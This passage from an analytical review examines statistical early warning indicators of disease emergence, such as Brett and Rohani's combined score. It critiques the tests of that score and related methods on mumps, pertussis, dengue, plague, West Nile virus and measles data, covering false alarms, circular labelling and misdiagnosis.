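Each Θ is the current value of an indicator, and each w is a fixed weight. D is 0.5 when the sum in the inner brackets is 0, 0.88 when it is 2, and 0.12 when it is −2. Brett and Rohani chose the weights by logistic regression to make D high in the simulations approaching the threshold and low in the others. A penalty on large weights kept the regression from fitting chance patterns in the simulated data.

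They chose the half-life and the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, training the algorithm on nine tenths of the data, testing it on the remaining tenth and repeating this for every tenth. The best average AUC was only 0.68, calculated on single moments of the simulations rather than whole records. This is partly because the regression treated every moment alike, including moments nine years before R reached 1, when there was little to detect. But the conditions were also favourable, because the simulations had no seasons or trend in reporting, and the training and test sets came from the same model.

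In the last step, Brett and Rohani set the alarm level at the value of D that minimized the sum of the share of approaching epidemics missed and the false alarm rate. This rule gives the two error rates equal weight.

### Weight on skewness, kurtosis and the coefficient of variation

The combined score beat every single indicator on the simulated data. Skewness, kurtosis and the coefficient of variation received most of the weight, and an alarm trained on only these three did almost as well as the full version. This is surprising because kurtosis and the coefficient of variation were the two worst indicators when used alone. Both received negative weights, so higher values of either lower the score.

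Brett and Rohani explain that the algorithm exploits imbalances among the three. The simple model of imports, transmission and recovery suggests how. In it, the coefficient of variation of the number infected is 1/√(h/g), where h is the import rate and g the recovery rate, and the skewness is (1 + R)/√(h/g). Rare imports raise both, so neither is a good guide to R by itself. But skewness divided by the coefficient of variation is 1 + R whatever the import rate, which gives 1.5 at R = 0.5 and 1.9 at R = 0.9. A score that adds skewness and subtracts the coefficient of variation can use this difference. The formulas apply to the number of people infected, not to four-week case reports, so this is probably only part of the explanation.

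The three statistics also stay the same if every count is multiplied by a constant, so the alarm works equally well on raw case numbers and on cases per head of population.

None of these three statistics measures how quickly case counts recover from a disturbance. The autocorrelations do, but they received less weight. A successful alarm would therefore show that the distribution of case counts changes recognisably as R approaches 1. This would be only indirect evidence of critical slowing down in the strict sense.

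### Mumps before the 2004–05 outbreak

England began vaccinating infants against mumps in 1988, and cases fell rapidly. Outbreaks occurred across the country in 2004 and 2005, mainly among people of university age. Public Health England supplied weekly counts of laboratory-confirmed cases for each local authority. New authorities had formed in the meantime, so Brett and Rohani used the 157 that had recorded mumps before 1988.

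Laboratory confirmation is an advantage. In *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals*, Arnold and Ferrari (2025) simulated measles among other illnesses with similar symptoms. They point out that the indicators depend on the accuracy of the diagnostic test and on how common the disease is compared with those other illnesses.

For England as a whole, the score passed the alarm level around 2000, about four years before the outbreak. Like the Kericho record, this one contains only one outbreak, so we can't estimate a false alarm rate from it. The local results are more informative. An average of 4.6 local authorities were above the alarm level in any week before 2000, compared with 23 at the start of 2004.

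The increase is fivefold, but only 23 of the 157 authorities (15%) had an alarm on the eve of a nationwide outbreak. Some of the other 134 could not have had one, because 32 authorities recorded no mumps between 1990 and 2004.

To test whether the alarms had occurred where large outbreaks followed, Brett and Rohani divided the authorities into those with large and small outbreaks. They set the boundary at 92 cases by fitting a two-group mixture model to the outbreak sizes. Most authorities above the alarm level before 2004 went on to have large outbreaks, and alarms were much less frequent where outbreaks stayed small. Leaving out the 32 authorities without cases made little difference.

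This is the best evidence in the mumps test, but differences in population may explain part of it. The boundary of 92 is a number of cases, not a rate per head, so a populous authority is more likely to have a "large" outbreak. Populous authorities also have more imports, so the indicators have more cases to draw on. Brett and Rohani found that authorities with larger outbreaks tended to have earlier alarms (the rank correlation between outbreak size and detection date was −0.66), and they suggested this explanation themselves. The alarms may therefore partly distinguish large places from small ones. Comparing authorities with similar populations would help show how much of the result is due to population size.

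The other weakness is the scoring. Brett and Rohani assumed that every alarm in an authority with a large outbreak was correct, no matter when it occurred. An alarm in the mid-1990s that lapsed and was followed by an outbreak ten years later would count as a success.

They also simulated a country with as many emerging areas as England had large outbreaks and as many quiet areas as it had small ones, treating each area as independent. The pattern of alarms was similar, except that fewer English authorities than simulated areas were above the alarm level in 2000. They speculate that mumps spread from a small group of authorities, perhaps those with many students. The data identify each authority only by a number, to protect patients' privacy, so they cannot show on their own whether the early alarms came from university towns. If mumps did spread this way, the 157 authorities were not independent,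 and the results amount to far fewer than 157 separate tests.

The combined score had the highest detection rate for most of the period after 2000, but the two autocorrelations and the index of dispersion did nearly as well on their own. Skewness, kurtosis and the coefficient of variation each did badly, as they had in the simulations.

D is meant to show whether R is approaching 1, and Brett and Rohani warn against reading it as a forecast of how large an outbreak will be or how soon it will come. They did not estimate R for England, so R may have passed 1 at any point in the four years between the alarm and the outbreak. Among authorities with large outbreaks, the score at the start of 2004 was not associated with the size of the outbreak.

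### Detection fatigue and a stricter alarm level

Alarms were rare in authorities with small outbreaks, but Brett and Rohani write that the total number of false positives before 2004 was relatively large. There were many authorities and many quiet years, and an average of 4.6 authorities above the alarm level each week comes to about 240 weekly alarms a year, years before any outbreak. Brett and Rohani worried that users would develop "detection fatigue" and stop responding.

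They attribute the problem to the rarity of outbreaks, together with an alarm level that gives equal weight to the rates of missed outbreaks and false alarms. If 10 of 500 areas are heading for an outbreak, missing one raises the missed outbreak rate by 10 percentage points, while 49 false alarms among the other 490 areas raise the false alarm rate by the same amount. The rule therefore treats one missed outbreak as equal to 49 false alarms. A health agency that must investigate each alarm may weigh the two errors differently.

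Raising the alarm level to 0.65 greatly reduced false positives but delayed the alarms for the 2004 outbreak. The two effects are hard to separate, because a gradually rising score takes longer to reach a higher level. Brett and Rohani leave the choice of level to public health authorities, since it depends on the human, economic and political consequences of missing an outbreak. They expect these consequences to be more serious for dengue than for mumps.

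The headline four-year warning comes from the same alarm level that produced the false positives. A stricter level would have given fewer false alarms but shorter warnings.

### Pertussis in 49 places

In most US states, pertussis declined through the 1950s and 1960s and reached its lowest point in the mid-1970s. It then returned, despite high reported vaccination coverage, and by the late 2000s annual incidence in many states was at levels not seen since the 1960s. Researchers still dispute the cause of the resurgence, and its timing varied widely between states. Incidence in Massachusetts rose through the 1980s and 1990s and then levelled off, while in Louisiana it stayed flat from 1980 until it rose in the 2000s.

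Brett and Rohani used monthly pertussis case reports from 1980 to 2000, converted to cases per head. They could not measure lead times as they had for mumps, because the states had no common outbreak date. Counting back from each state's first large outbreak did not work well either. The indicators began in 1980, so states with early outbreaks had short records and dropped out at longer lead times, which made the results hard to interpret beyond four years.

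They therefore asked a simpler question, whether the alarm could distinguish states with a resurgence from states without one. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each state's monthly incidence and classed the state as resurgent if the line sloped upwards and the slope was significant at the 0.05 level. This gave 37 resurgent places, including Washington, DC, and 12 that were not resurgent.

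From 1990, almost all the resurgent states were above the alarm level, but so were 30% to 50% of the others (four to six of 12). With so few states, one more or less changes the false alarm rate by eight percentage points. Resurgence was common in this sample, so an alarm that sounded everywhere would have been right in 37 of 49 places (76%). Where outbreaks are rare, the same false alarm rate would make most alarms wrong.

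The AUC, calculated from the states' scores at each date, passed 0.8 around 1992 and later levelled off at about 0.9. Brett and Rohani call the classification reliable from 1992. But national incidence began to rise in the late 1970s, so by 1992 many of the 37 states had been in a resurgence for more than ten years. The alarm was therefore detecting a rise already in progress, not predicting one.

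It is also unclear whether pertussis in these states matched the simulations. All the simulated diseases stayed below the epidemic threshold until the very end, and imported cases kept them going. Pertussis was circulating in the United States throughout, and Brett and Rohani did not estimate R for any state. Some states may have passed the threshold before 1980, in which case the alarm was used in conditions it was not trained on.

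### Labels from the data that the alarm reads

The greater problem is that the alarm used the same incidence data, from 1980 to 2000, as the regression that decided which states were resurgent. By 1992 the alarm had used more than half of these data, and by 2000 it had used all of them. One would therefore expect the AUC to grow even if the method could not predict resurgence.

Brett and Rohani's supplementary comparison shows this. They reran the regression on the data available up to each date and used the result as a second alarm. Its AUC approached 1 as the date approached 2000, which they note is expected because the regression is then compared with itself. The alarm trained on simulations had nearly the same AUC as the second alarm until the mid-1990s and a lower one afterwards.

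The comparison favours the regression, since the regression defined the correct answers, but the pertussis test still gives no evidence that the alarm detects anything beyond a rise in cases. Brett and Rohani report that the alarm outperformed mean incidence alone. However, states differ in their usual level of reported pertussis, so the mean is a poor way to rank them by how much the disease has grown. The trend in incidence is a fairer simple comparison, and the alarm did not outperform it by the mid-1990s.

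The labels are uncertain because the test of the slope, like the ordinary test for Kendall's tau, ignores the correlation between neighbouring months. Some of the 37 states may therefore have had a long fluctuation rather than a resurgence. The circularity can also make the alarm look worse than it is. Incidence in Louisiana rose only after the record ended, so if the regression showed no rise before 2000, an alarm there in the late 1990s would count as false even though it would have been a useful warning.

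Brett and Rohani had better labels available, since elsewhere in the same work they used annual incidence up to 2012 to set a boundary between large and small pertussis outbreaks. They could have compared the 1992 scores with what happened in each state over the following twenty years. This would have tested whether the alarm predicts later outbreaks, and would not have required the exact date of each one.

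### Explanations for the false alarms

Brett and Rohani think the reasons for the false alarms varied from state to state. They attribute those in Delaware and Oklahoma to isolated outbreaks in communities with low vaccination coverage, unconnected with the national trend. They suggest that the alarm in Wyoming may have detected a late resurgence that the regression missed.

These explanations are plausible, but Brett and Rohani found them after seeing which alarms were wrong, and they did not examine the correct alarms in the same way. An outbreak in an under-vaccinated community could also have set off an alarm in one of the 37 resurgent states, where the alarm would count as correct. If Wyoming is mislabeled, other states may be too.

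The long memory of the indicators may have contributed in Oklahoma. Brett and Rohani cite an account of a pertussis epidemic there from 1986. With a half-life of three years, case counts from an outbreak in the mid-1980s would still have had about a quarter of their original weight in the early 1990s. In that case the alarm would have been reacting to a past outbreak rather than wrongly predicting a new one. *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*, which Brett co-authored, also mentions sporadic outbreaks as a possible reason for the false detections and argues that publishing such weaknesses helps decision-makers.

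### Training on pertussis instead of simulations

Brett and Rohani also trained a second version of the alarm on the pertussis data to reproduce the regression labels. They intended its performance as an upper limit on what the eight indicators could achieve, and the version trained on simulations did nearly as well. Both versions gave the most weight to skewness, kurtosis and the coefficient of variation. This suggests that simulated epidemics differ from quiet periods in ways similar to how states with rising incidence differ from states with flat incidence, although the simulations were built for mumps.

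The version trained on simulations produced more alarms in both groups of states. Brett and Rohani think its alarm level was too low for the United States because they had chosen the population settings to resemble England. The alarm level may therefore need adjusting for each country, which would require the local outbreak records that the method is meant to work without.

They then reversed the test, applying to mumps a version trained on pertussis that used only the three main indicators. The national alarm came within two months of the original date. Fewer local authorities had alarms, whether or not a large outbreak followed. The timing for dengue and plague also hardly changed. The method is thus not very sensitive to its training data, but this comparison does not measure how often its alarms are right.

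Later studies have also used simulations for training. *An early warning indicator trained on stochastic disease-spreading models with different noises* (2024) gives practical reasons for this, including privacy restrictions and the cost of collecting and labelling real records. *Early detection of disease outbreaks and non-outbreaks using incidence data* (2024) likewise trains a classifier on both outbreaks and non-outbreaks.

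The choice of training simulations matters. Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on general equations instead of a disease model, and it did better than the usual indicators on records from several fields. On simulated outbreaks, however, *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* reports an AUC of 0.54 for the network and 0.55 to 0.57 for the usual indicators, all close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The same review describes the combined score of Brett and Rohani as promising but unproven in other contexts.

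### A second look at pertussis, from 1992 to 2007

The review cites one other test on real pertussis data, the case study in *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*, which covers US states between 1992 and 2007. It uses the same dataset as the first test and shares an author with it, so it is not an independent replication. But instead of training an alarm, it uses Kendall's tau to measure trends in the variance, the coefficient of variation and the lag-1 autocorrelation.

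Southall, Brett and their co-authors ranked the states by annual incidence. Vermont was in the top tenth in 14 of the 16 years, more often than any other state. Mississippi and Louisiana were each in the bottom tenth in 12 years. They then compared Vermont with Mississippi, which had the highest childhood vaccination rate in the country and did not allow non-medical exemptions.

It detrended each state's data in two ways, by subtracting a smoothed average of the state's own record and by subtracting the average of all the contiguous states in the same month. The second method avoids choosing a bandwidth but assumes that the states are alike. The table shows the resulting trends.

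| Indicator | Vermont, either method | Mississippi, own average subtracted | Mississippi, average of all states subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Strong rise | Slight rise or flat | Rise |
| Coefficient of variation | Slight fall | Slight fall or flat | Rise |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Mixed | Slight rise | Rise |

The study interprets Vermont's rising variance and slightly falling coefficient of variation as characteristic of emergence, but the trend in variance depends on the window length and the period analyzed. The variance rose strongly for most windows between 15% and 55% of the length of the series and fell strongly for longer ones. The variance also increased from 1995 to 2003 and then declined, so tau was slightly positive over the whole period in the main analysis but slightly negative over the last four years.

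Vermont is also a poor place to look for a warning. It had a statewide outbreak in 1996, near the start of the period, and its incidence was very high in almost every year. It had no long quiet stretch before an outbreak, so a rising variance could reflect epidemics that were already happening.

The study draws no conclusion about Mississippi. Subtracting the average of all states made every indicator rise, which might point to elimination, but the variance of case counts should fall before elimination. Subtracting the state's own average gave a pattern closer to emergence. The study acknowledges that the states were not alike, which probably explains part of the difference between the two results. If cases climb in other states while Mississippi's stay flat, subtracting the average of all states creates a downward trend in Mississippi's record, and its variance can grow even though nothing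 has changed there.

Reporting frequency mattered less. The study combined the monthly data into longer periods, up to five years, and the trends in variance and the coefficient of variation stayed largely the same in both states. But the five-year totals left only three data points, so agreement there means little.

*The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* lists this study among those that used the indicators to distinguish places where epidemics would occur from places where they would not. That overstates the result, because the study reports neither a sensitivity nor a false alarm rate, and in the state intended as the quiet comparison, the direction of the trend depended on the detrending method.

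## Dengue in Puerto Rico and plague in Madagascar: outbreaks that began with an introduction

Mumps and pertussis circulated throughout the tests in England and the United States, so there were always some cases for the alarm to analyze. Brett and Rohani also tested the alarm, without refitting its weights, on two insect-borne diseases, dengue in Puerto Rico and bubonic plague in Madagascar. Some of these outbreaks began when an infection reached a place that had been free of it.

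### Four serotypes that come and go

Dengue is a viral disease that *Aedes* mosquitoes spread between people. The virus has four serotypes, DENV-1 to DENV-4. Infection with one gives lifelong immunity to that serotype but only brief protection against the other three. Each serotype therefore has its own R, which outbreaks of the others can change. A large DENV-2 outbreak, for example, lowers the R of DENV-3, which then rebounds as the protection fades. These changes may be too quick for the theory of critical slowing down, which assumes that R changes gradually.

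Serotypes can also die out locally. In Puerto Rico, DENV-3 was absent from 1995 to 1998, and DENV-1 and DENV-4 were absent from about 2000 until 2007 or 2008. Only DENV-2 circulated throughout. Brett and Rohani used weekly counts of laboratory-confirmed cases, separated by serotype, and reported eight alarms.

| Serotype | Alarm | What happened | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DENV-1 | Around 1998 | A small rise in cases | None given |
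| DENV-1 | None before 2007 | The serotype returned | Missed |
| DENV-1 | About 2008 | Outbreak in 2009 | 1 year |
| DENV-2 | 1998 | A small outbreak | None given |
| DENV-2 | Start of 2004 | Outbreak of 2006 | 18 months before take-off |
| DENV-3 | Roughly 1999 to 2004 | A small outbreak in late 2001, with at most 22 confirmed cases a week | None given |
| DENV-3 | 2007 or 2008 | Large outbreak in 2008 | About 6 months |
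| DENV-4 | Mid-1998 | Outbreak in late 1998 | About 4 months |
| DENV-4 | 2007 | The serotype returned | None, the alarm followed the return |

### Hits, misses and doubtful alarms

The score for this record depends on the definition of an outbreak. Brett and Rohani set a minimum outbreak size for mumps but not for dengue, so the table below compares four possible definitions.

| Events that count | Events with a warning | Alarms that count as correct |
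|---|---|---|
| The outbreaks of 1998 (DENV-4), 2006, 2008 and 2009 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| The same four, plus the small outbreaks and the small rise in DENV-1 | Unknown | 7 of 8 |
| The same four, plus the returns of DENV-1, DENV-3 and DENV-4 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 8 |
| Only outbreaks after continuous transmission (DENV-2 in 2006, DENV-3 in 2008) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |

The alarm looks best under the second definition, but if small outbreaks count as successes, the small outbreaks that had no alarm must count as misses. Brett and Rohani do not list those, so the sensitivity is unknown. The fourth definition is closest to the theory. Brett and Rohani attribute the 2006 and 2008 outbreaks to a growing number of people without immunity, which raised R gradually while the virus was still circulating. Even for these two serotypes, half of the alarms were not followed by a large outbreak.

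*The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* lists only these two successes, with lead times of 18 and 6 months, and omits the other six alarms. It also describes the re-emergence of dengue as a slow process caused by the introduction of one serotype after another, although each serotype arrives suddenly and it is the number of susceptible people that builds up slowly.

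The first DENV-3 alarm lasted about five years, and an observer could not have known that the small 2001 outbreak would be the only one during that time. The alarm ended around 2004, when R should have been rising towards the 2008 outbreak if Brett and Rohani's explanation is right, and did not return until about six months before that outbreak. The score may have been reacting to the 2001 cases, which kept at least half their weight until late 2004 because of the three-year half-life.

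The four serotypes share the same mosquitoes, weather and surveillance system, so they are not four independent tests either. One favourable season or one change in laboratory practice could set off several alarms at once. Three of the eight alarms began in or around 1998, and three more in 2007 or 2008.

For DENV-2, Brett and Rohani compared the score with a straight line fitted to the logarithm of all case counts since January 1995. The line detected the 2006 outbreak less well, even at a looser significance level. This is better evidence than the pertussis comparison, where the same kind of line had defined the correct answers. But it covers only one outbreak, and a line that starts in 1995 responds slowly because the small outbreak of 1998 pulls up its early part. A line fitted to the most recent few years would have been a stronger baseline.

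### Why a returning serotype gives no warning

Brett and Rohani expected the alarm to miss the return of DENV-1, because an absent virus produces no cases. In the simple model of imports, transmission and recovery, the mean and variance are both proportional to the import rate, so without imports both are zero for every value of R below 1. The autocorrelation is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by the variance. R could therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.99 without changing the case counts.

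R could also rise above 1. Children born in Puerto Rico after DENV-1 died out could not catch it there until it returned, so the number of susceptible people grew every year. By 2007, R for DENV-1 may already have been above 1. If so, the alarm of about 2008 would have given a useful year's warning of a large outbreak, but only after the disease had crossed the epidemic threshold. The same may be true of the DENV-4 alarm in 2007.

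If travellers had brought in a few DENV-1 infections every month, the problem would have been smaller, because the resulting chains of cases would have grown longer as immunity declined. The simulated epidemics used to train the alarm all had such imports. Without regular imports, only a direct measure of immunity, such as a blood survey, could show that R was rising, but Arnold and Ferrari note that data on susceptibility are often impractical to collect.

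Brett and Rohani write that methods based on trends in case counts also cannot predict other sudden arrivals, such as an influenza virus with a new combination of genes or an infection like Ebola that crosses from animals to people.

### One territory and one algorithm

The evidence on dengue comes from one territory and one algorithm. *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* covered 37 studies up to September 2022 and found no other dengue test. Nobody seems to have published one between 2024 and October 2026.

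In the closest recent work, *Stochastic dengue outbreak modeling and study using nonlinear analytical techniques*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of mosquitoes and people to 1,096 daily counts from Imphal West, a district in north-eastern India. Their model closely reproduced the outbreaks of 2023, 2024 and 2025. They checked whether the simulated counts were as ordered and random as the real ones, but not whether any statistic changed before the outbreaks.

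Health agencies use simpler warning systems. *Forecasting and Early Warning Systems for Dengue Outbreaks*, a narrative review, describes systems that issue an alert when case numbers, mosquito counts or weather conditions pass a set level. They typically give one to six weeks of warning, whereas the alarm preceded four dengue outbreaks by 4 to 18 months. Comparing both methods on the same records, including their false alarms, would show whether the longer warning is worth having.

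### Plague in Madagascar in 2017

Rodents carry the plague bacterium, and fleas pass it to people. Those infected usually develop bubonic plague, which causes fever and painful swollen lymph nodes. If the infection reaches the lungs, it becomes pneumonic plague, which can spread from person to person through droplets.

*Madagascar can build stronger health systems to fight plague* (Bonds, Ouenzar and colleagues, 2018) describes how the 2017 outbreak began. In August, a flea bit a 31-year-old man who was visiting the central highlands. The infection spread to his lungs, and he died on a journey by shared taxi through the capital, Antananarivo. The authorities detected the outbreak a week later. More than 2,200 confirmed, probable and suspected cases followed.

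Brett and Rohani applied the alarm to the daily counts of bubonic plague. It sounded 27 days after the first reported case, about 30 days before the main rise in late September. They acknowledge that this outbreak developed much faster than those of mumps and pertussis. In the training simulations, R took ten years to reach 1.

An alarm on day 27 is based on very little data. The three-year half-life hardly matters over four weeks, so every day since the first case had almost the same weight, and the indicators were calculated from about 28 numbers. With so few, they depend strongly on the length of the record. If one case is reported on the first day and none afterwards, the coefficient of variation after n days is √(n − 1), which rises from 2.8 after 9 days to 5.2 after 28. Skewness and kurtosis also grow with the length of the record, and these three statistics have the largest weights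 in the score.

The bubonic counts may also be the wrong series. Most of the cases notified in 2017 were pneumonic, the form that spreads between people. If most bubonic patients caught the disease from fleas, their number reflects the amount of plague among rodents and is a poor measure of R in people. In the simple model, these cases are imports, and more imports raise the mean and the variance even when R stays the same.

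### Three in four bubonic cases were probably not plague

During the outbreak, health workers reported every suspected case of plague, and the available tests often disagreed. In *Analytical framework to evaluate and optimize the use of imperfect diagnostics*, ten Bosch, Andrianaivoarimanana and colleagues (2022) used the results of three tests on 2,136 samples to estimate how many patients were really infected. Their statistical model treats each patient's true status as unknown and finds the test error rates and share of infected patients that best explain the combinations of results.

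They estimated that 7% to 15% of all notified cases were infected, including 4% of pneumonic cases and about a quarter of bubonic cases (some 81 of 357 patients). These figures hold only if samples from infected patients contained detectable bacteria. If only half of those samples had, the bubonic share would have been 45%.

Antibiotics could have hidden some real cases. *Factors Influencing Atypical Clinical Presentations during the 2017 Madagascar Pneumonic Plague Outbreak* reports that 55% of a group of hospital patients had antibiotics active against plague in their blood on admission. Few of these patients had confirmed or probable plague, which also suggests that doctors diagnosed it too often.

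The errors changed over time. The share of notified bubonic cases that were truly infected was about half as large in the peak weeks, from late September to late October, as in the five weeks before. Overreporting is common when an outbreak attracts a lot of attention, according to ten Bosch and colleagues. *Trends of Human Plague, Madagascar, 1998–2016* describes an earlier example, a pneumonic outbreak in the capital in 2004 that caused panic and many unconfirmed reports.

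After correcting for these errors, ten Bosch and colleagues found that bubonic infections doubled every 24 days in the first six weeks, compared with every 13 days in the raw notifications. Over 30 days, a 13-day doubling time gives a fivefold increase, and a 24-day doubling time gives about a 2.4-fold increase. The rise that the alarm supposedly predicted was therefore partly an increase in reporting.

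*The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks*, which ten Bosch co-authored, says that the effect of misdiagnosis on the alarm is unclear. The alarm sounded in late August, before the worst of the overreporting, so misdiagnosis probably distorted the recorded outbreak used to judge the alarm more than the alarm itself. The 30 days run from the alarm to the surge in notifications. The authorities probably learned of the outbreak before that surge, so the alarm's advantage over ordinary surveillance was shorter than 30 days and may have been zero.

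The false reports in Madagascar came in a burst, and simulations by Arnold and Ferrari show how much bursts of misdiagnosis can weaken the indicators. With a perfect test, their best indicator of approaching measles, the autocovariance, had an AUC of 0.70. They then added an illness that resembled measles, was about seven times as common and came in epidemics of its own, and used a test that was right 90% of the time. Every indicator's AUC fell to within 0.05 of 0.5, the value expected from guessing. When a similar amount of background illness arrived at a steady rate, the autocovariance still had an AUC of 0.72.

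Brett and Rohani tested only 2017, so their plague test gives no false alarm rate. Bubonic plague returns to Madagascar every year, mostly between October and April, so an alarm in late August followed by more cases could be normal. The next season would make a good control. Between August 2018 and April 2019, health workers reported 211 bubonic cases, and 94 of the 194 samples tested positive on both the rapid and the molecular test. Both counts are higher than the 81 bubonic infections estimated for the 2017 outbreak, although the 2017 figure covers only four months. The 2017 bubonic series may therefore not contain an exceptional outbreak. If the method also gave an alarm in late August 2018, it was detecting the start of the plague season.

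### Combining several data series for West Nile virus

The counts for both dengue and plague were sparse or unreliable, and one remedy is to monitor several data sources at once. Delecroix, ten Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate resilience indicators to anticipate vector-borne disease outbreaks*, tested this using only simulated data for West Nile virus, which mosquitoes spread among birds and sometimes pass to humans and horses.

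Their model contained mosquitoes, two bird species, humans and horses, with a continuing supply of infected birds from outside. In 100 simulations, R rose from 0.7 to 1 over 428 weeks, and in another 100 it stayed at 0.8. They compared the variance and autocorrelation of single series, such as the number of infected horses, with indicators that combine up to four series, such as the average of the variances.

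The combined indicators had an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.79 for single series, a small gain for up to four times as much data. The best combined indicator reached 0.94 and the best single one 0.88. The advantage of combined indicators grew when the simulated authorities sampled less often or detected fewer infections. Series from species at the centre of transmission gave no better warning than series from species at its edge.

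Variance did better than autocorrelation on single series, with an average AUC of 0.86 against 0.73. Delecroix and colleagues explain that infections were so rare far from the threshold that the series had long runs of zeros, which made autocorrelation erratic. The dengue series must have had similar runs whenever a serotype was absent.

The method would not transfer directly to dengue. All the West Nile series reflected a single R, so averaging them reduced noise. Each dengue serotype has its own R, and averaging across serotypes could hide one that is approaching the threshold when the other three are not. The simulations also left out seasons and diagnostic errors, and Delecroix and colleagues call for tests on real data. Their indicators, like the alarm, work only after someone has detected the virus.

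## Measles in Niger and California: tests through fitted models and online searches

Measles seems a good disease for testing critical slowing down, because falling vaccination can raise R gradually over many years. Yet nobody seems to have published a test of whether variance and autocorrelation rose in raw measles counts before an outbreak. The two best-known studies are indirect. For Niger, Tredennick and colleagues computed the indicators on epidemics they simulated with models fitted to real cases. For California, Pananos, Bury and colleagues computed them on tweets and Google searches about measles and vaccination (*Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior*, 2017).

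### A different warning sign in 60 British cities

*Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks* (Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross, 2015) comes closest to a test on raw counts. It analyses two-week measles totals from 60 British cities between 1944 and 1966. The paper concerns a danger that slowing down cannot reveal. If R is already above 1 but nobody is infected, the arrival of an infected person can start an outbreak without any other change. Mathematicians call such a state a saddle because it is stable against some disturbances and unstable against others. DENV-1 in Puerto Rico may have been in this state before it returned in 2007.

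Nobody can foresee the arrival from case counts, so Kuehn and colleagues tried to detect the growth that follows it while cases are still few. They fitted an exponential growth rate to each city's most recent counts and raised an alarm when the rate exceeded a threshold. An alarm counted as correct if infections passed a tenth of the city's largest outbreak within the next two and a half months, or within five months in a second version.

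Averaged over the cities, the alarm's sensitivity was higher than its false alarm rate, so it did better than guessing, though Kuehn and colleagues acknowledge that it was far from perfect. Short stretches of data made the growth rate unreliable and caused false alarms, while long ones produced very few correct predictions. Unlike the Kericho test, this one counted false alarms on real records. But the alarm responds to cases that are already growing, so it can't show whether the fluctuations changed while R was still below 1.

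### Why simulate an epidemic that really happened

Tredennick and colleagues did not run the indicators directly on the case counts from Niger because they argued that this could give the right answer for the wrong reason. Case counts show when an outbreak happened, but not when R passed 1. If the variance rose before an outbreak, the cause might be slowing down, more imports or better reporting, and as in Kericho, the counts alone don't show which.

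They therefore fitted a transmission model to the real counts and computed the indicators on epidemics simulated with it. In a simulation, the analyst knows R at every moment and can repeat the same return of measles hundreds of times.

The model contains an epidemic threshold, so some slowing down near it is almost guaranteed, and the simulations can't show that slowing down happened in Niger. The real data supply the conditions that could hide it, such as the strength of seasonality, the import rate, the share of cases reported and the size of random swings in transmission. The study therefore estimates whether the signal would be strong enough to detect in cities like these.

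### Four cities and 12,000 simulated returns of measles

The data are weekly measles reports from Agadez, Maradi, Niamey and Zinder for 1995 to 2005. The cities had average populations of about 150,000 to 750,000, and their outbreaks came two to five years apart. In the worst week, one city reported 60 cases and another 1,845.

The model is SEIR, like the one behind the mumps alarm, with births, vaccination and imported infections. R is approximately (b/g)(S/N), the simple model's b/g multiplied by the susceptible share of the population. Tredennick and colleagues fixed the incubation period at 8 days, the infectious period at 5 days and vaccination coverage at 70%. They estimated the other parameters, including the seasonal pattern of transmission, separately for each city.

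The fitted models predicted the next week's cases fairly well, explaining 55% of the variation in Agadez and 89% in Maradi. They also did better than a standard seasonal time-series model that does not represent infection. However, a prediction one week ahead depends heavily on the latest count, so its accuracy is little evidence that the model reproduces the quiet years between outbreaks, which an early warning would have to use.

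To simulate conditions just after a large outbreak, Tredennick and colleagues cut the number of susceptible people to between 0.01% and 50% of its fitted starting value, set infections to zero and let births replenish the susceptible population until R reached 1. They ran 500 simulations for each combination of six starting levels and four cities, producing 12,000 simulated records.

They then took the period from the start of a simulation to the end of the year in which R reached 1 and split it in half. The AUC measures how well an indicator separated the second halves, near the threshold, from the first halves, far from it.

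Variance, mean, index of dispersion, autocovariance and lag-1 autocorrelation did equally well, with AUCs often close to 1 after the deepest outbreaks. Skewness, kurtosis and the coefficient of variation did poorly in every city and at every starting level, although these three have the most weight in Brett and Rohani's alarm.

All the useful indicators did worse when more people were still susceptible at the start, because R then returned to 1 faster. In the simulations, births add about 5% to the population each year and 30% of newborns are unvaccinated, so the number of susceptible people grows by about 1.5% of the population a year. If a case would infect 15 others in a wholly susceptible population, R reaches 1 when one person in 15 is susceptible. If almost no one is susceptible at the start, this takes about five years, allowing for deaths, and leaves about 130 weekly counts in each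 half. If the susceptible share starts at half the threshold, it takes less than three years and leaves about 70.

The mean again did as well as the variance, so the study gives no reason to prefer the more complicated statistics. Two choices also made the test easier than real surveillance. The second half runs to the end of the year in which R reached 1, so it can include months when R was already above 1 and cases were growing. The indicators also used "expected cases", which probably means cases before the model added random reporting errors.

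Tredennick and colleagues interpret the fact that variance and autocorrelation rose together as support for slowing down. They argue that stronger disturbances without a loss of stability would have raised only the variance. This reasoning works in their simulations, where the share of cases reported is constant, but in real records better reporting can also raise both indicators.

### How deep an outbreak has to be

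The good results depend on outbreaks that leave few people susceptible. To check how often this happens, Tredennick and colleagues used the fitted models to simulate 100 records for each city and counted the outbreaks that reduced the susceptible population to less than half its starting value, the mildest depletion they had tested. The last column of the table shows how much each fitted model improved on the statistical model in AIC, a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters.

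| City | Outbreaks deep enough to reach the tested range | Improvement in AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Agadez | 0.9% | 61 |
| Maradi | 21% | 26 |
| Zinder | 26% | 43 |
| Niamey | 100% | 248 |

In Agadez, almost no outbreak would be followed by an approach to the threshold like those in the test. Even at the 50% level, the AUCs were low for most cities, so an outbreak in Maradi or Zinder that only just qualifies would give little warning. Tredennick and colleagues conclude that the method may not be practical for cities like Agadez, but they maintain that slowing down is present in measles dynamics.

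Outbreaks regularly left a long enough quiet period only in Niamey, the capital, where the fitted model also improved most on the statistical model it was compared with. The encouraging AUCs therefore apply with confidence to only one of the four cities. This check is itself uncertain because it uses the same fitted models, and the model for Agadez fitted worst. Niger's population has also grown substantially since 2005.

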